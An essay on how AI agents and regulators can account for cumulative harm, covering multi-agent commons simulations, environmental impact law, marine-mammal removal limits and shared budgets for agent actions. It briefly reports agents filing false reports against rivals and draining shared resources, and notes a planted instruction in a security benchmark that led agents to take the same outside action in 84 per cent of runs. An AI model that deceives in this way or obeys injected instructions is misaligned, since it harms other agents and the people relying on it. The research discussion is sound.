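None of these experiments gave the agents a side-effect penalty. The prompt in the energy experiment included a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but no penalty for it. Rehm's agents could fine one another, but only under laws they had written and passed themselves.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) comes closest to testing a side-effect penalty. In one of its three simulations, between 4 and 20 agents share a lake fishery and can report one another for breaking its rules. Under the simplest system, any report removes the accused agent, which earns nothing from then on. This punishes an agent for allegedly breaking a rule, whereas a side-effect penalty would penalize it for its effect on the lake.

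Agents told to win at all costs filed false reports against competitors. Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking a reliability score for each agent over time and lowering it more sharply for repeated false reports. Judging reports one at a time could not distinguish occasional mistakes from systematic abuse.

The experiments therefore show that groups of agents can overuse a shared resource, but not that penalties would fail to stop them. The GovSim lake seems well suited to a per-step penalty. Suppose the lake is full, and a designer penalizes each agent based on how many fewer fish the lake will hold next month than if that agent had caught nothing and the others had caught the same amount.

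| Catch per agent | Lake next month | Lake if one agent abstains | Charge per agent | Total of five charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 tons | 80 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 tons | 0 | 40 | 40 | 200 |

The charge is zero at the sustainable catch and large above it, and the five agents' charges add up to more than the loss. Above that catch, an agent's charge would be zero only if the other four were going to destroy the fishery anyway, as with the overdetermined loss of the beetle. It is not known whether language models would respond to such a charge, but a researcher could test this with small changes to GovSim.

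### From a lake to a forest

Habitat would be harder to manage than GovSim's fishery. GovSim's agents know how much fish is left, how fast it grows back and how low it can fall before the fishery collapses. They see the result of overfishing within a month, and a lake with only 5 tons left would be full again after five months without fishing. In the forest, a patch takes ten years to regrow, and it may be that nobody knows the beetle needs more than 30 patches. If the collapse came thirty rounds after the damage, a 12-round run would end before it and count as a success.

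Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people took more from a shared resource when they were unsure how much there was, which suggests that uncertainty might make AI agents less careful too. The energy reserve in their study is more like a habitat than the lake is, because it recovers slowly when nearly empty and its capacity wears out. All three models drained the reserve when it refilled too slowly to meet demand.

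The agents' incentives also differ. Even a selfish agent has a reason not to ruin the lake, because it would lose its own future catch, whereas a landowner who clears a patch loses nothing when the beetle dies out. The experiments probably understate the problem in that respect, although a track-laying agent has no reason to clear more forest than its track needs.

Some measures that helped in the simulations would be difficult to arrange in a forest. Agents that clear patches years apart can't discuss their plans each month, and someone would have to know how much clearing is safe before telling them what would happen if everyone exceeded that amount. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* predicts similar failures where agents manage real reservoirs or power lines, and warns that agents instructed to respect a shared resource may lose out to others that take more.

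## How environmental assessment counts small actions together

Governments faced the problem of cumulative habitat loss long before anyone built AI agents. Many now require an environmental impact assessment, which predicts how a project such as a road or a mine will affect its surroundings, so that officials can consider those effects before approving the project. Some laws also require a cumulative effects assessment, which predicts the combined effects of the project and everything else that affects the same place.

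Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, searched the laws of 195 countries. They confirmed that 186 have a national impact assessment law and found that 113 of these (61 per cent) mention cumulative effects. They think poor implementation probably keeps these provisions from reaching their potential.

### Starting from the resource

The idea comes from the United States, where the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major actions. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations under the act that defined a cumulative impact as the impact of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. Under the full definition, which the International Association for Impact Assessment reproduces, such impacts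 can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". Clearing seventy patches therefore counts the same whether one company clears them all or seventy landowners clear one each.

An ordinary assessment starts with a project and lists what it will change, while a cumulative assessment starts with a resource, such as a trout fishery or a wetland, and estimates how much more harm it can absorb. The association's practical guide, *Cumulative Effects Assessment*, tells assessors to evaluate a project's effects "in addition to" those of other actions, never "compared to" them. A seventieth clearing looks trivial compared with the sixty-nine before it, so assessors need to consider the loss from all seventy together.

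The method has five main steps. Suppose a company wants to clear one patch of the forest for a track.

1. **Choose the resource.** Here it is the beetle, which the company might never have thought about.
2. **Set boundaries in space and time.** The area is the whole forest, because the beetle depends on all of it. The period covers at least ten years, because a patch takes that long to grow back.
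3. **List the other actions.** People cleared 40 patches last year, other owners have permission to clear 25 this year, and the local plan includes four more clearings next year.
4. **Estimate the combined effect.** None of these patches will have regrown by next year, so they all count.
5. **Compare the result with a limit.** More than 30 patches must stand.

| Action | Patches removed | Patches left |
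|---|---|---|
| Past clearings | 40 | 60 |
| Clearings with permission | 25 | 35 |
| The proposed track | 1 | 34 |
| Expected clearings | 4 | 30 |

An assessment of the track alone would report 34 patches and a surviving beetle, but including the four expected clearings shows that the beetle would die out.

The assessment doesn't settle whether present or future projects should be limited. *Determining the Environmental Consequences of Cumulative Effects*, a chapter in the Council's 1997 handbook *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, describes a situation in which likely but uncertain future actions would push the total past the limit. An official must then decide whether to refuse or change the present project to leave room for them. The chapter calls this situation "generally unexplored".

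Even so, the assessment detects a loss that a marginal calculation would miss. If the plan included six more clearings instead of four, the beetle would die out with or without the track. A per-step penalty based on a forecast that included those clearings would not penalize the track for the loss of the beetle, but the cumulative total would still show that the forest would end up with 28 patches.

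### Where the boundaries go

The second step, setting the boundaries, requires the most judgement. Boundaries that are too narrow leave out other people's clearings, while boundaries that are too wide make every clearing look negligible. One patch is 1 per cent of this 100-patch forest but only 0.1 per cent of a region with 1,000 patches.

Both problems came up in a dispute over access to private timberland inside the Colville National Forest in Washington State. Schultz (2012), in *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA*, reports that a US Forest Service biologist worried that including a nearby project could make the effects look less significant. An agency wildlife biologist had also proposed looking ten years ahead, but the agency looked only three. The court thought a longer period would have been better but accepted the agency's choice. An assessment of a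 beetle that takes thirty years to die out would need a much longer period than either.

Assessors also need a baseline. American agencies must describe a "no-action alternative", which resembles the inaction baseline of a side-effect penalty. The Council on Environmental Quality warns that these descriptions are often inadequate for counting cumulative effects, because most resources are already changing. It recommends describing how the resource has changed and how it would probably change without the project, which also guards against shifting baselines.

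### Effects that add up and effects that interact

The fourth step is harder when effects interact. In the handbook's example, one project would kill 25 per cent of the trout in a river and another would kill 10 per cent. If the effects are additive, the two together kill 35 per cent. If the second project kills a tenth of the trout that survive the first, the total is 32.5 per cent. The total can also exceed 35 per cent. Hydropower turbines, for example, kill some fish and stun others, which attracts predators that eat more. Ecologists call a combined effect synergistic when it is larger than the sum of the separate effects.

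The handbook's table of example effects includes a region that has already lost 78 per cent of its original wetlands. Current actions remove 1 per cent of the existing wetlands a year for five years, the proposed project removes 0.5 per cent, and future actions remove 1.5 per cent a year for ten years. The table gives the cumulative loss as 95 per cent of the original wetlands, but applying each rate to the wetlands that remain gives about 82 per cent. The project accounts for only about 0.1 percentage points of this, so an assessment of the project alone would give little reason to object to it.

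Researchers have no single method that can cover many pressures and also show how they interact. *Moving Beyond Silos in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Hodgson, Halpern and Essington, 2019) explains that mapping can cover ten or more pressures on an ecosystem but generally assumes that their combined effect is the sum of their separate effects. Experiments can reveal interactions but become impractical with more than three pressures. Testing every combination of three pressures, each either present or absent, takes eight treatments, and ten pressures would take 1,024.

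The beetle is affected only once the total habitat loss passes a threshold, so an assessor has to add up the lost patches before working out what the loss means for the beetle. An assessor who instead works out what each of the seventy clearings would do alone to an otherwise full forest will find no effect from any of them, and adding up those results gives a total of zero.

### How American agencies used the method

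For years, many agencies hardly used cumulative effects analysis. The handbook's opening chapter, *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*, cites a review of 89 environmental assessments that agencies announced in the first half of 1992. Environmental assessments are short documents for projects that agencies don't expect to have significant effects. Only 35 of the 89 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions.

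The gap matters because short assessments are so common. In a typical year at the time, agencies prepared about 45,000 of them and only 450 full impact statements. At that ratio, small projects would do as much total harm as large ones if each did a hundredth as much on average. These figures don't measure the harm the projects did, but with so many small projects, agencies can't assume that the large ones matter most.

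The Forest Service's record of analyzing cumulative effects on wildlife was mixed at best. Schultz (2010), in *Challenges in Connecting Cumulative Effects Analysis to Effective Wildlife Conservation Planning*, studied agency documents and interviewed people about how they did the analyses. The analyses relied on measurements of habitat and failed to account for long-term or broad-scale effects, so they did not accurately show what was happening to the animals. Schultz identified insufficient monitoring as the main obstacle. The regulations did not require agencies to fill gaps in the data with new research.

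In an online discussion of the article, *Cumulative Effects Analysis*, some readers who knew the agency's work disagreed about how much this mattered. One pointed out that the Lolo National Forest in Montana harvested 2,500 acres a year, and at that rate would take 50 years to log 7 per cent of its forested land. Another doubted that thinning 80 acres surrounded by thousands of untouched acres could endanger any species. Schultz replied that biologists in the region had consistently told her that the agency's projects could still pose a threat. The objection is reasonable for a species that lives throughout the forest, but much weaker for one that lives mainly in the logged 7 per cent.

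Courts often forced agencies to assess cumulative effects more fully. In one case that Schultz describes, the Army Corps of Engineers had approved filling part of a wetland on Galveston Island in Texas. The loss was not biologically significant by itself, but a court required the Corps to consider it together with development expected elsewhere on the island. In a case about logging in Alaska, the Forest Service first argued that its existing forest plan had covered the cumulative effects, and then that the next plan would. The court rejected both arguments. The same court later stopped the agency from relaxing a forest-wide limit on road density one timber sale at a time without assessing the combined effect.

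### Exempting small projects one at a time

The clearest dispute about small actions was over categorical exclusions, which exempt whole classes of projects from detailed review. In 2003 the Forest Service created one for projects that reduce wildfire risk. It applied anywhere in the national forests and covered up to 1,000 acres of thinning and similar work and up to 4,500 acres of planned burns per project.

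The agency had never assessed the cumulative effects of all these projects, arguing that it would consider them project by project. In *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007), a federal appeals court found this contradictory, because the purpose of an exclusion is to spare officials from assessing those effects for each project. The agency therefore had to assess them for the whole category, which could affect more than a million acres a year. If that was impractical, the court said, the agency should not have used an exclusion.

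A congressional audit found that the Forest Service approved nearly three-quarters of its vegetation management projects from 2003 to 2005 under categorical exclusions, which involve the least scrutiny. Together, these projects covered almost half of the total area treated.

An exclusion is the legal counterpart of a tolerance that a designer applies separately to each action. Both save effort if the exempt actions add up to very little, but someone has to check the total. The appeals court required the agency to check it in advance. Before deciding to ignore clearings below the tolerance, a designer could similarly estimate how many of them all the agents will make.

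It is less clear whether cumulative assessment has saved much habitat. *Cumulative Effects as a Decision‑Forcing Analysis* reports that few studies have tested whether projects would have turned out differently without it. The American act also does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option, so an agency can correctly predict that a project will push a species past its limit and still approve it.

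### Clearing that never reaches an assessor

Australia's federal law failed at an earlier stage, because most clearing was never referred for federal assessment. In *Lots of loss with little scrutiny*, Ward and colleagues (2019) found that over 7.1 million hectares were cleared without referral, while officials could have examined about half a million hectares at most.

Referred and unreferred clearing together affected 1,390 species, or 84 per cent of those in the study. The Mount Cooper striped skink lost 25 per cent of its potential habitat and the southern black-throated finch lost 10 per cent. Koalas lost about a million hectares, but this was only 2.3 per cent of their potential habitat because their range is large. These figures measure the loss of habitat that the species could use, not the number of animals that died.

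The Biodiversity Council's *We must assess 'cumulative impacts' to protect nature* (2023) reports that the federal environment department advised that losing as little as one hectare could have a significant impact on koalas. The lack of scrutiny was therefore not simply due to a rule exempting small clearings. Very few farmers applied for approval, even though most of the clearing in koala habitat was for grazing.

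Even if they had applied, the minister would not have had to add up the clearings. Environmentalists challenged the approval of an iron ore mine in Tasmanian devil habitat because the minister had not considered its impact together with the impacts of logging and other mines. In 2015 the Full Federal Court ruled that the law did not require this. The main exception was for the effects of coal mining and coal seam gas projects on water.

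In November 2025 the Australian Parliament passed a major reform of national environmental law. It provides for a national environmental protection agency and binding national standards, and removes exemptions for some land clearing, including clearing of regrowth at least 15 years old. This should bring more clearings to the regulator's attention, but officials would still have to consider their effects together. Officials could identify clearings without relying on landowners to report them, since Ward and colleagues used satellite data to find clearing that had not been referred for assessment.

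### A small loss that counted

The European Union's Habitats Directive gives officials more power to refuse a project. They may normally approve one only if they are certain it will not harm the integrity of a protected site, alone or in combination with other projects. An exception allows harmful projects for reasons of overriding public interest if there is no alternative and the government compensates for the damage.

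In *Sweetman v An Bord Pleanála* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice considered how small a loss can harm a site's integrity. A planned bypass around Galway, in Ireland, would have permanently destroyed about 1.47 hectares of limestone pavement, a rare habitat of bare, fissured rock. This was roughly 0.5 per cent of the approximately 270 hectares in the protected site. The Irish planning board accepted that the loss was significant locally but concluded that it would not harm the site's integrity.

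The court ruled that a project harms a site's integrity if it prevents the lasting preservation of the features that justified protecting the site. The permanent, irreparable loss of part of a priority habitat could do this even if most of the habitat remained. The court's adviser, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, had warned that a more lenient test could lead to "death by a thousand cuts", as officials approved one small loss after another. About 183 roads like this one would have removed all the site's limestone pavement.

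The reasoning is less helpful for losses that look temporary. Sharpston accepted that projects with no appreciable effect need no assessment, and that digging a trench for a pipeline would not harm a site's integrity if the damage could be repaired. A patch of forest that regrows in ten years is more like the trench than the limestone. If officials neglected the requirement to consider projects in combination, they could approve seventy such clearings as temporary and lose the beetle.

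### The Dutch nitrogen programme

The Netherlands tried to combine exemptions for small harms with a limit on their total. Nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry settles on protected heaths, bogs and dunes, where it helps common grasses crowd out rarer plants. Many of these areas already received more nitrogen than their vegetation could tolerate. A programme that began in 2015 was meant to reduce the total amount of nitrogen while leaving room for new development.

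The programme used thresholds for how many moles of nitrogen a project would add to a hectare of protected land each year (one mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams).

| Added nitrogen per hectare per year | What the project needed |
|---|---|
| up to 0.05 mol | no permit |
| more than 0.05 and up to 1 mol | no permit, but in many cases a notification |
| more than 1 mol | a permit |

Once projects had used 95 per cent of the room set aside for exempt activities at a site, the upper threshold fell to 0.05 mol. The programme's designers therefore kept a running total, unlike a designer who ignores every penalty below some level. They justified the exemptions by predicting that cleaner farms and the restoration of damaged areas would more than make up for the new nitrogen.

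In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that a government could, in principle, assess many small projects together in advance. But the assessment had to remove all reasonable scientific doubt about harm to the sites, and it could not rely on measures whose future benefits were still uncertain. In May 2019 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, applied this ruling and struck down the programme as a basis for permits and exemptions. Thousands of farms and other businesses that had relied on an exemption no longer had valid permission.

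In January 2025, in a case brought by Greenpeace, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to bring nitrogen deposition below the critical level on at least half the area of nitrogen-sensitive protected habitat by the end of 2030.

The same mistake is possible in the forest. Suppose 35 patches stand and a planting programme is expected to restore ten more. A designer counts those ten as if they already existed and exempts eight small clearings from any penalty, because all eight together would still leave 37 patches. If the saplings die, only 27 patches remain and the beetle disappears.

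### The American retreat since 2025

The US definition of cumulative effects was in the Council's regulations, not in the act. As Schultz notes, the phrase "cumulative impacts" did not appear in the hearings before Congress passed the act, although lawmakers did object to important decisions made in "small but steady increments". The act also did not expressly give the Council the power to issue regulations, which President Carter authorised by executive order.

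This made the definition easier to remove. The Council withdrew all of its regulations through an interim rule that took effect in April 2025, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025). It confirmed the decision in a final rule with the same title (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Council concluded that it has no authority to bind other agencies. The act still requires agencies to study environmental effects, but each now relies mainly on its own procedures.

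The Supreme Court narrowed the requirement in another way in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court faulted the board for not fully examining the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects and that courts should give substantial deference to agencies' decisions about how far an assessment extends.

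The case was strictly about what one railway would cause others to do, not about adding many small projects together. But it also matters for cumulative assessment, because step three lists other people's projects. If an agency leaves some out, opponents will now find it harder to persuade a court to intervene.

Congress went further on 1 December 2026, when the House passed a bill that the Senate had approved in November and sent it to the President. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) calls its changes to the act the most substantial since 1969. The version that senators introduced in September would have given the lead agency a greater role in defining which effects are reasonably foreseeable, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026). It would also have exempted Army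 Corps water projects that cost less than $50 million, according to *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026). Under such a rule, none of twenty projects costing $49 million each would require review under the act, though together they would cost almost $1 billion.

### The case for narrower review

Supporters of these changes argue that assessment has become too slow and expensive. The Associated Press' *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025) cites a study that found reviews often run to nearly 600 pages and take almost five years. Representative Bruce Westerman, who sponsored an earlier House bill, said the act had become a "bureaucratic bottleneck". According to Morales's *House Committee Advances SPEED Act* (2025), that bill would have limited reviews to effects that a project "proximately" causes. This test excludes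 consequences that are too remote from the project.

Delay can also harm the environment. McCarthy, in *The Fall of Permitting Reform*, cites stalled transmission lines and clean energy projects at risk of cancellation. A review that delays a wind farm for five years may protect some habitat while power stations keep burning gas. Opponents of the House bill, such as Representative Jared Huffman, agreed that the process had become unwieldy but argued that reviews prevent costly mistakes and that weakening them would lead to more lawsuits.

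Another objection is that predicting other people's actions is largely guesswork. One participant in the discussion of Schultz's article pointed out that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, especially when nobody knows which projects will go ahead, where, or how the climate will change. Lawyers can then attack whatever the agency writes. This is a good reason to be modest about step three, but it applies only to the future, since the agency can use a map to count the 40 patches that people have already cleared.

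The objection about cost is strongest when every applicant has to repeat the same work. The Council's handbook listed 26 public projects by four agencies that the analysis of a single mining project would have to consider. If an agency kept one up-to-date count for the whole region, each applicant would only need to add its own project. This would reduce the work while still counting the total, although somebody would have to pay for the monitoring.

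### Duty, data and the power to refuse

A side-effect penalty for many agents would need similar arrangements, including someone responsible for counting their actions together. The ten owners in the forest might each install a well-designed penalty, but none of them is responsible for the total. Australian officials were in much the same position when they considered one mine at a time.

The person with that duty also needs data from everyone. Each agent could report planned clearings to a shared register, and satellite images could reveal unreported ones. The register would have to record the state of the beetle as well as the number of patches, because Schultz found that habitat measurements alone could mislead. It should also count regrowth only once the trees are standing, to avoid repeating the Dutch mistake.

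A register without the power to refuse clearing would resemble the American act. An agent could learn that its clearing would leave only 30 patches, receive the correct penalty for the beetle, and still go ahead because its reward was larger than the penalty. To prevent this, agents would have to ask permission before clearing, and the register's keeper would need the power to refuse. The keeper would also need a rule for choosing among owners, since refusing whoever asks last rewards those who clear early.

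All of this is expensive, which is an argument for penalties on single actions. An agent can calculate its own penalty without a regulator, a register or the cooperation of its neighbours. That may be enough to protect standing trees, but protecting the beetle requires adding up the habitat loss from everyone's actions.

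## Limits on the total instead of charges per action

Once somebody keeps a running total of everyone's clearings, they can also refuse any clearing that would take the total past a limit. If C is the damage so far, c is the damage from the next action and B is the limit, the action can go ahead only if

C + c ≤ B

If the forest's cap is 60 missing patches, nobody may make the sixty-first clearing, however profitable it would be.

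A cap also works when a loss is overdetermined, because it doesn't depend on any agent's marginal contribution or share of the blame. If there are 60 patches and ten agents each ask to clear four, only five of them can go ahead under the same cap. That leaves 40 patches, and the beetle survives.

### A yearly number of whales

Since 1994, the United States has compared human-caused deaths of marine mammals with a limit on the total. Until then, officials had to detect a decline before they acted. NOAA Fisheries, the federal fisheries agency, gives the example of dolphins that tuna boats caught by accident in the eastern tropical Pacific. Experts needed 17 years to collect enough data to show that the dolphins qualified as depleted.

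Congress therefore introduced the potential biological removal level, which is the largest number of animals that people can remove from a population while still letting it reach or stay at a healthy size. The yearly figure is

N × ½R × F

N is a low estimate of the population, R is the highest rate at which it could grow, and F is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1. For whales and dolphins, R is usually 4 per cent a year. With 1,000 animals and a recovery factor of 0.5, the level is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 10 deaths a year. This population could grow by at most about 40 animals a year, so the formula leaves three-quarters of that growth for recovery.

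The formula includes this margin so that a depleted population should have a 95 per cent chance of recovering past a target size within 100 years (Mosnier, Hammill and colleagues, 2017, *PBR*). Deaths from nets, ships and hunting all count towards the same limit, so a fishery that kills one whale a year can't treat that death as negligible.

However, NOAA Fisheries' *Frequent Questions—Potential Biological Removal* describes the level as a benchmark and "not a limit or a cap". Exceeding it does not by itself stop further fishing trips. If commercial fishing pushes deaths above the level, the agency has to convene a team to help it plan how to bring deaths back below the level within six months.

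For the North Atlantic right whale, the level is 367 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.73 deaths a year, according to NOAA Fisheries' *North Atlantic Right Whale (Eubalaena glacialis)* (2024), so a single death in a year exceeds it. An estimated 14.8 adults and juveniles died each year from 2018 to 2022, about 20 times the level. The agency assumes that people caused all of these deaths, because people had caused all 33 deaths in an earlier set of adult and juvenile carcasses for which examiners could determine the cause.

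The North Atlantic right whale population fell by 26 per cent between 2011 and 2020. The decline has since slowed, but deaths remain too high for the population to recover. *Population size estimation of North Atlantic right whales from 1990-2024* puts the number at 384 at the start of 2024.

Most right whales killed by people die after getting tangled in fishing gear. The formula gave a clear limit, but Congress would not accept the cost of meeting it and paused new rules on lobster and crab gear in 2022. NHPR's *House votes to extend regulatory pause on lobster fishery* (2026) reports that the House voted in September 2026 to extend the pause by seven years. The bill then went to the Senate. A Massachusetts lobsterman called the vote a relief after years of rulings that had threatened the business. An animal welfare campaigner said that gear had injured or killed 31 right whales since the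 pause began.

Harbour porpoises have done better. NOAA's *Harbor Porpoise Bycatch* reports that accidental catches off the US east coast have stayed below the level since 2010, with an estimated 62 animals caught in 2023. *Mitigation of marine mammal bycatch in U.S. fisheries since 1994* found that porpoise deaths in the Gulf of Maine followed the size of the cod catch, which suggests that limits on cod fishing, rather than porpoise protection, caused the first decline.

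McDonald, Lewison and Read (2016), in *Evaluating the efficacy of environmental legislation*, compared five plans covering 15 marine mammal populations and found mixed results. The successful plans had simple rules that most crews followed. The unsuccessful ones had complex rules and poor compliance, and some covered very small populations. Other populations had no plan. In 2008 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 14 of the 30 populations that met the legal conditions for a team did not have one.

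### Limits on disturbed land

Canada's recovery strategy for boreal caribou aims to keep at least 65 per cent of each herd's range undisturbed. In a range of 10,000 square kilometres, all disturbances together could therefore cover at most 3,500. The strategy estimates that a herd at this level has a 60 per cent chance of sustaining itself, a much smaller safety margin than the one for whales. The 65 per cent figure is a target, so officials still have to apply it when they decide on particular roads and wells.

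A dispute in British Columbia did lead to a cap. The Blueberry River First Nations have rights under Treaty 8 in the north-east of the province, where the government had permitted industrial projects for decades. In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled that the province had breached the treaty. Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) explain in *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8* that the province did so by letting the combined impacts meaningfully diminish the nations' ability to exercise their rights.

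According to *B.C. Supreme Court rules that cumulative effects of industrial development infringed treaty* (Terry, Fortier and colleagues, 2021), the ruling was the first in which a Canadian court found a treaty breach in the cumulative effects of many policies and permitted projects instead of one specific project. The province could not defend itself by pointing out that each permit was minor. In a passage quoted by West Coast Environmental Law (2021), the court faulted the province for allowing extensive development "without assessing the cumulative impacts".

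The court ordered the province to stop authorizing activities that unjustifiably infringed the treaty and to negotiate enforceable ways of managing cumulative impacts, according to MLT Aikins' *Blueberry River First Nation Wins Treaty Rights Case*. The two sides reached an agreement in January 2023. Oil and gas companies may now disturb at most 750 hectares of new land a year, and more than 650,000 hectares that the nations value highly are protected from resource development (BOE Report, 2023). The agreement also set up a $200 million fund to restore land (Fasken, 2023).

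Companies can produce unlimited oil and gas on land they have already disturbed, which gives them a good reason to put new wells on old sites. A limit on habitat loss should probably encourage this. But the 750-hectare limit is yearly, so companies could disturb 15,000 hectares of new land in twenty years without breaking it. The total will keep growing unless restoration keeps up. The agreement slows the loss, but the protected areas do more to limit the eventual total.

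The province has since written the cap into law. The Government of British Columbia's *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023) defines a "disturbance cap", which can limit area or length, and attaches a direction on how to allocate it. The Government of British Columbia (2024) then announced a more detailed plan for nearly 53,000 hectares, which the energy regulator must follow when it considers new development. *Regulation and Litigation of Cumulative Effects Post-Yahey* concludes that the arrangement's effectiveness remains to be seen.

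### A limit for one agent

Researchers who train AI agents by reward call the equivalent problem a constrained Markov decision process. The designer defines a reward r for the task and a separate cost c for damage. The agent then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[Σ r(t)], subject to E[Σ c(t)] ≤ B

E is the average over all possible outcomes of a run. An algorithm may still use a penalty to find this policy, but it adjusts the penalty's weight until the agent meets the limit.

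A limit on the average total still allows individual runs to exceed it. An agent that clears 50 patches in half of its runs and 70 in the other half meets an average limit of 60, yet it wipes out the beetle in the runs where it clears 70. There is only one forest, so the designer needs every run to stay within the limit.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, propose a stricter check before each step of a language-model agent's work. A program keeps track of the remaining budget, which is the original budget minus all costs so far:

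B(t) = B − C(t)

It then samples possible outcomes of the next action and calculates a weighted average of the harm from the worst ones. The action fits the budget only if this average is at most B(t), so a risky early step leaves less of the budget for later ones. An unusually bad outcome can still do more harm than this average.

A charge and a cap can also work together. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a program that prices each action against a safe default, such as drafting a large refund for a person to approve. The program carries out the refund only if the price fits within a fixed reserve, and otherwise falls back on a safer option. In tests across four settings, the reserve that released half of the agent's authority to act ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, so a designer can't simply copy a limit from one kind of work to another. Each reserve also covers only actions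 within one defined boundary, so ten owners with separate reserves still have no limit on what their agents do together.

### Fifty agents with one account

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) extends the idea to a group. In its simulation, 50 agents buy supplies for one company. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company will accept $250,000 of possible unrecoverable loss per trading day. It can usually recover about three-quarters of a purchase's value. Then a supplier's price jumps, and every agent has a sensible reason to buy at once.

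The researchers compared two kinds of control. One checked each purchase separately, limiting its size and how often each agent could buy. The other used a shared account that reserved 52 per cent of each order's value before the order went out, an amount that should cover the loss on 95 per cent of orders. The account refused any order whose reservation would take the total past $250,000.

| Number of agents | Separate checks: loss as a multiple of the limit | Shared account |
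|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 1 | about 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | about 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | about 0.48 |

With 50 agents, the separate checks approved every purchase, yet the total exceeded the limit in all 300 runs. With the shared account, the total never exceeded the limit.

Much of this result is simple multiplication, since the company's limit stays the same while 1,000 agents buy about 20 times as much as 50 do, and 20 × 2.4 is 48. The simulated agents placed orders at random with set probabilities and were not language models. The result is still useful to a designer, because a check that is safe in a test with ten agents can fail when the company adds more, even if no agent behaves differently.

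Splitting the limit equally among the 50 agents would be safe but wasteful. Each agent would get $5,000, but a typical $15,000 purchase needs a reservation of $7,800, so most purchases would be impossible even when hardly any other agents were buying.

Halting all purchases once losses reached the limit also worked less well. The final loss was 1.03 times the limit, or 2.2 times when losses took 50 time steps to become visible. A forest agency that relied on last year's satellite image would face a similar delay, so agents need to reserve a patch before they clear it.

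The shared account allowed all the routine purchases before the price jump but only 14 per cent of those in the rush. Once the rush had used up the budget, even routine purchases had to wait for a new budget. Letting a supervisor approve a limited number of exceptions brought the share of purchases allowed after the rush back to 93 per cent. This added $75,000 of exposure, though the supervisor had approved it openly.

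The account also depends on accurate prices. When it reserved half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32 per cent of runs. When it reserved four times too much, agents could complete only 5 per cent of the purchases by value. Reserving too much is easier to notice than reserving too little, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend erring on that side.

Correlated losses are harder to handle. When the price jump also cut the company's recoverable share from 75 to 25 per cent, losses exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs, although the account still showed a safe balance. Raising the reservations during the rush helped only if the system detected the change almost at once, and was useless after a delay of ten steps. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler regard pricing such connected effects as the main open problem.

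Evidence from real language-model agents suggests the problem will be common. In records from a public security benchmark, a single planted instruction led to the same outside action in 84 per cent of runs on average, even though the agents had different tasks.

All of this concerns money, where a dollar lost on one order is worth the same as a dollar lost on another. Patches of forest are less interchangeable. Their recovery can also be delayed together. For example, a drought could slow regrowth everywhere, so that it takes fifteen years when the allowance was based on ten.

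### Designing a cap for the forest

A cap on clearing in the 100-patch forest could require at least 40 patches to remain standing, ten more than the number at which the beetle dies out. All ten owners' agents would share one ledger. An agent that wanted to clear a patch would first ask the ledger's keeper to reserve it, and the keeper would then count that patch as cleared. If the agent changed its plans, the reservation would lapse.

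This protects the beetle in the simple version of the example, but not under the Levins model, in which continual clearing can destroy it while about 71 patches stand. The cap therefore also needs a yearly limit. If people clear a share k of the standing patches each year, beetles occupy h − (e + k)/c of all patches in the long run. To keep them on at least 10 of the 100, the keeper has to ensure that

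k ≤ c(h − 0.10) − e

With the same rates as before, c = 0.10 and e = 0.03, the limits are as follows.

| Patches standing | Largest share cleared per year | Patches cleared per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 6 |
| 80 | 4% | 3.2 |
| 60 | 2% | 1.2 |
| 40 | 0% | 0 |

The allowance shrinks faster than the forest and reaches zero at 40 patches, so one rule limits both the yearly rate and the total. If people used the full allowance every year, the forest would settle at about 74 patches. Like the formula for marine mammals, the rule lets people take only what the population can replace.

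Suppose the beetle's threshold is unknown, but equally likely to be any number from 21 to 40. Keeping 31 patches then gives it a 50 per cent chance of surviving, keeping 35 gives 70 per cent, and keeping 40 gives 95 per cent. Better research makes the choice of how many patches to keep more accurate. This is an advantage over per-step penalties, under which learning more about the threshold could reduce the charge for the beetle to zero for each of ten agents.

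Each extra patch kept as a margin raises the beetle's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.025 if the beetle is worth 0.5. Leaving the patch alone forgoes a reward of 0.05 and avoids 0.01 of damage to the trees, a net loss of 0.04. On those figures the margin isn't worth keeping. It becomes worthwhile if the beetle is worth more than 0.8, or if people think extinction shouldn't be traded against tracks and fields.

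Patches differ in value, so the keeper could count a patch that joins two halves of the forest as three patches. Right whale records already use fractional counts. The agency may count a whale as 0.75 of a death if it swims off with rope in its mouth and nobody can tell how badly it is hurt. In the purchasing simulation, agents completed 1.8 times as much business by value when the limit weighted orders by how much the company could recover as when it ignored that difference.

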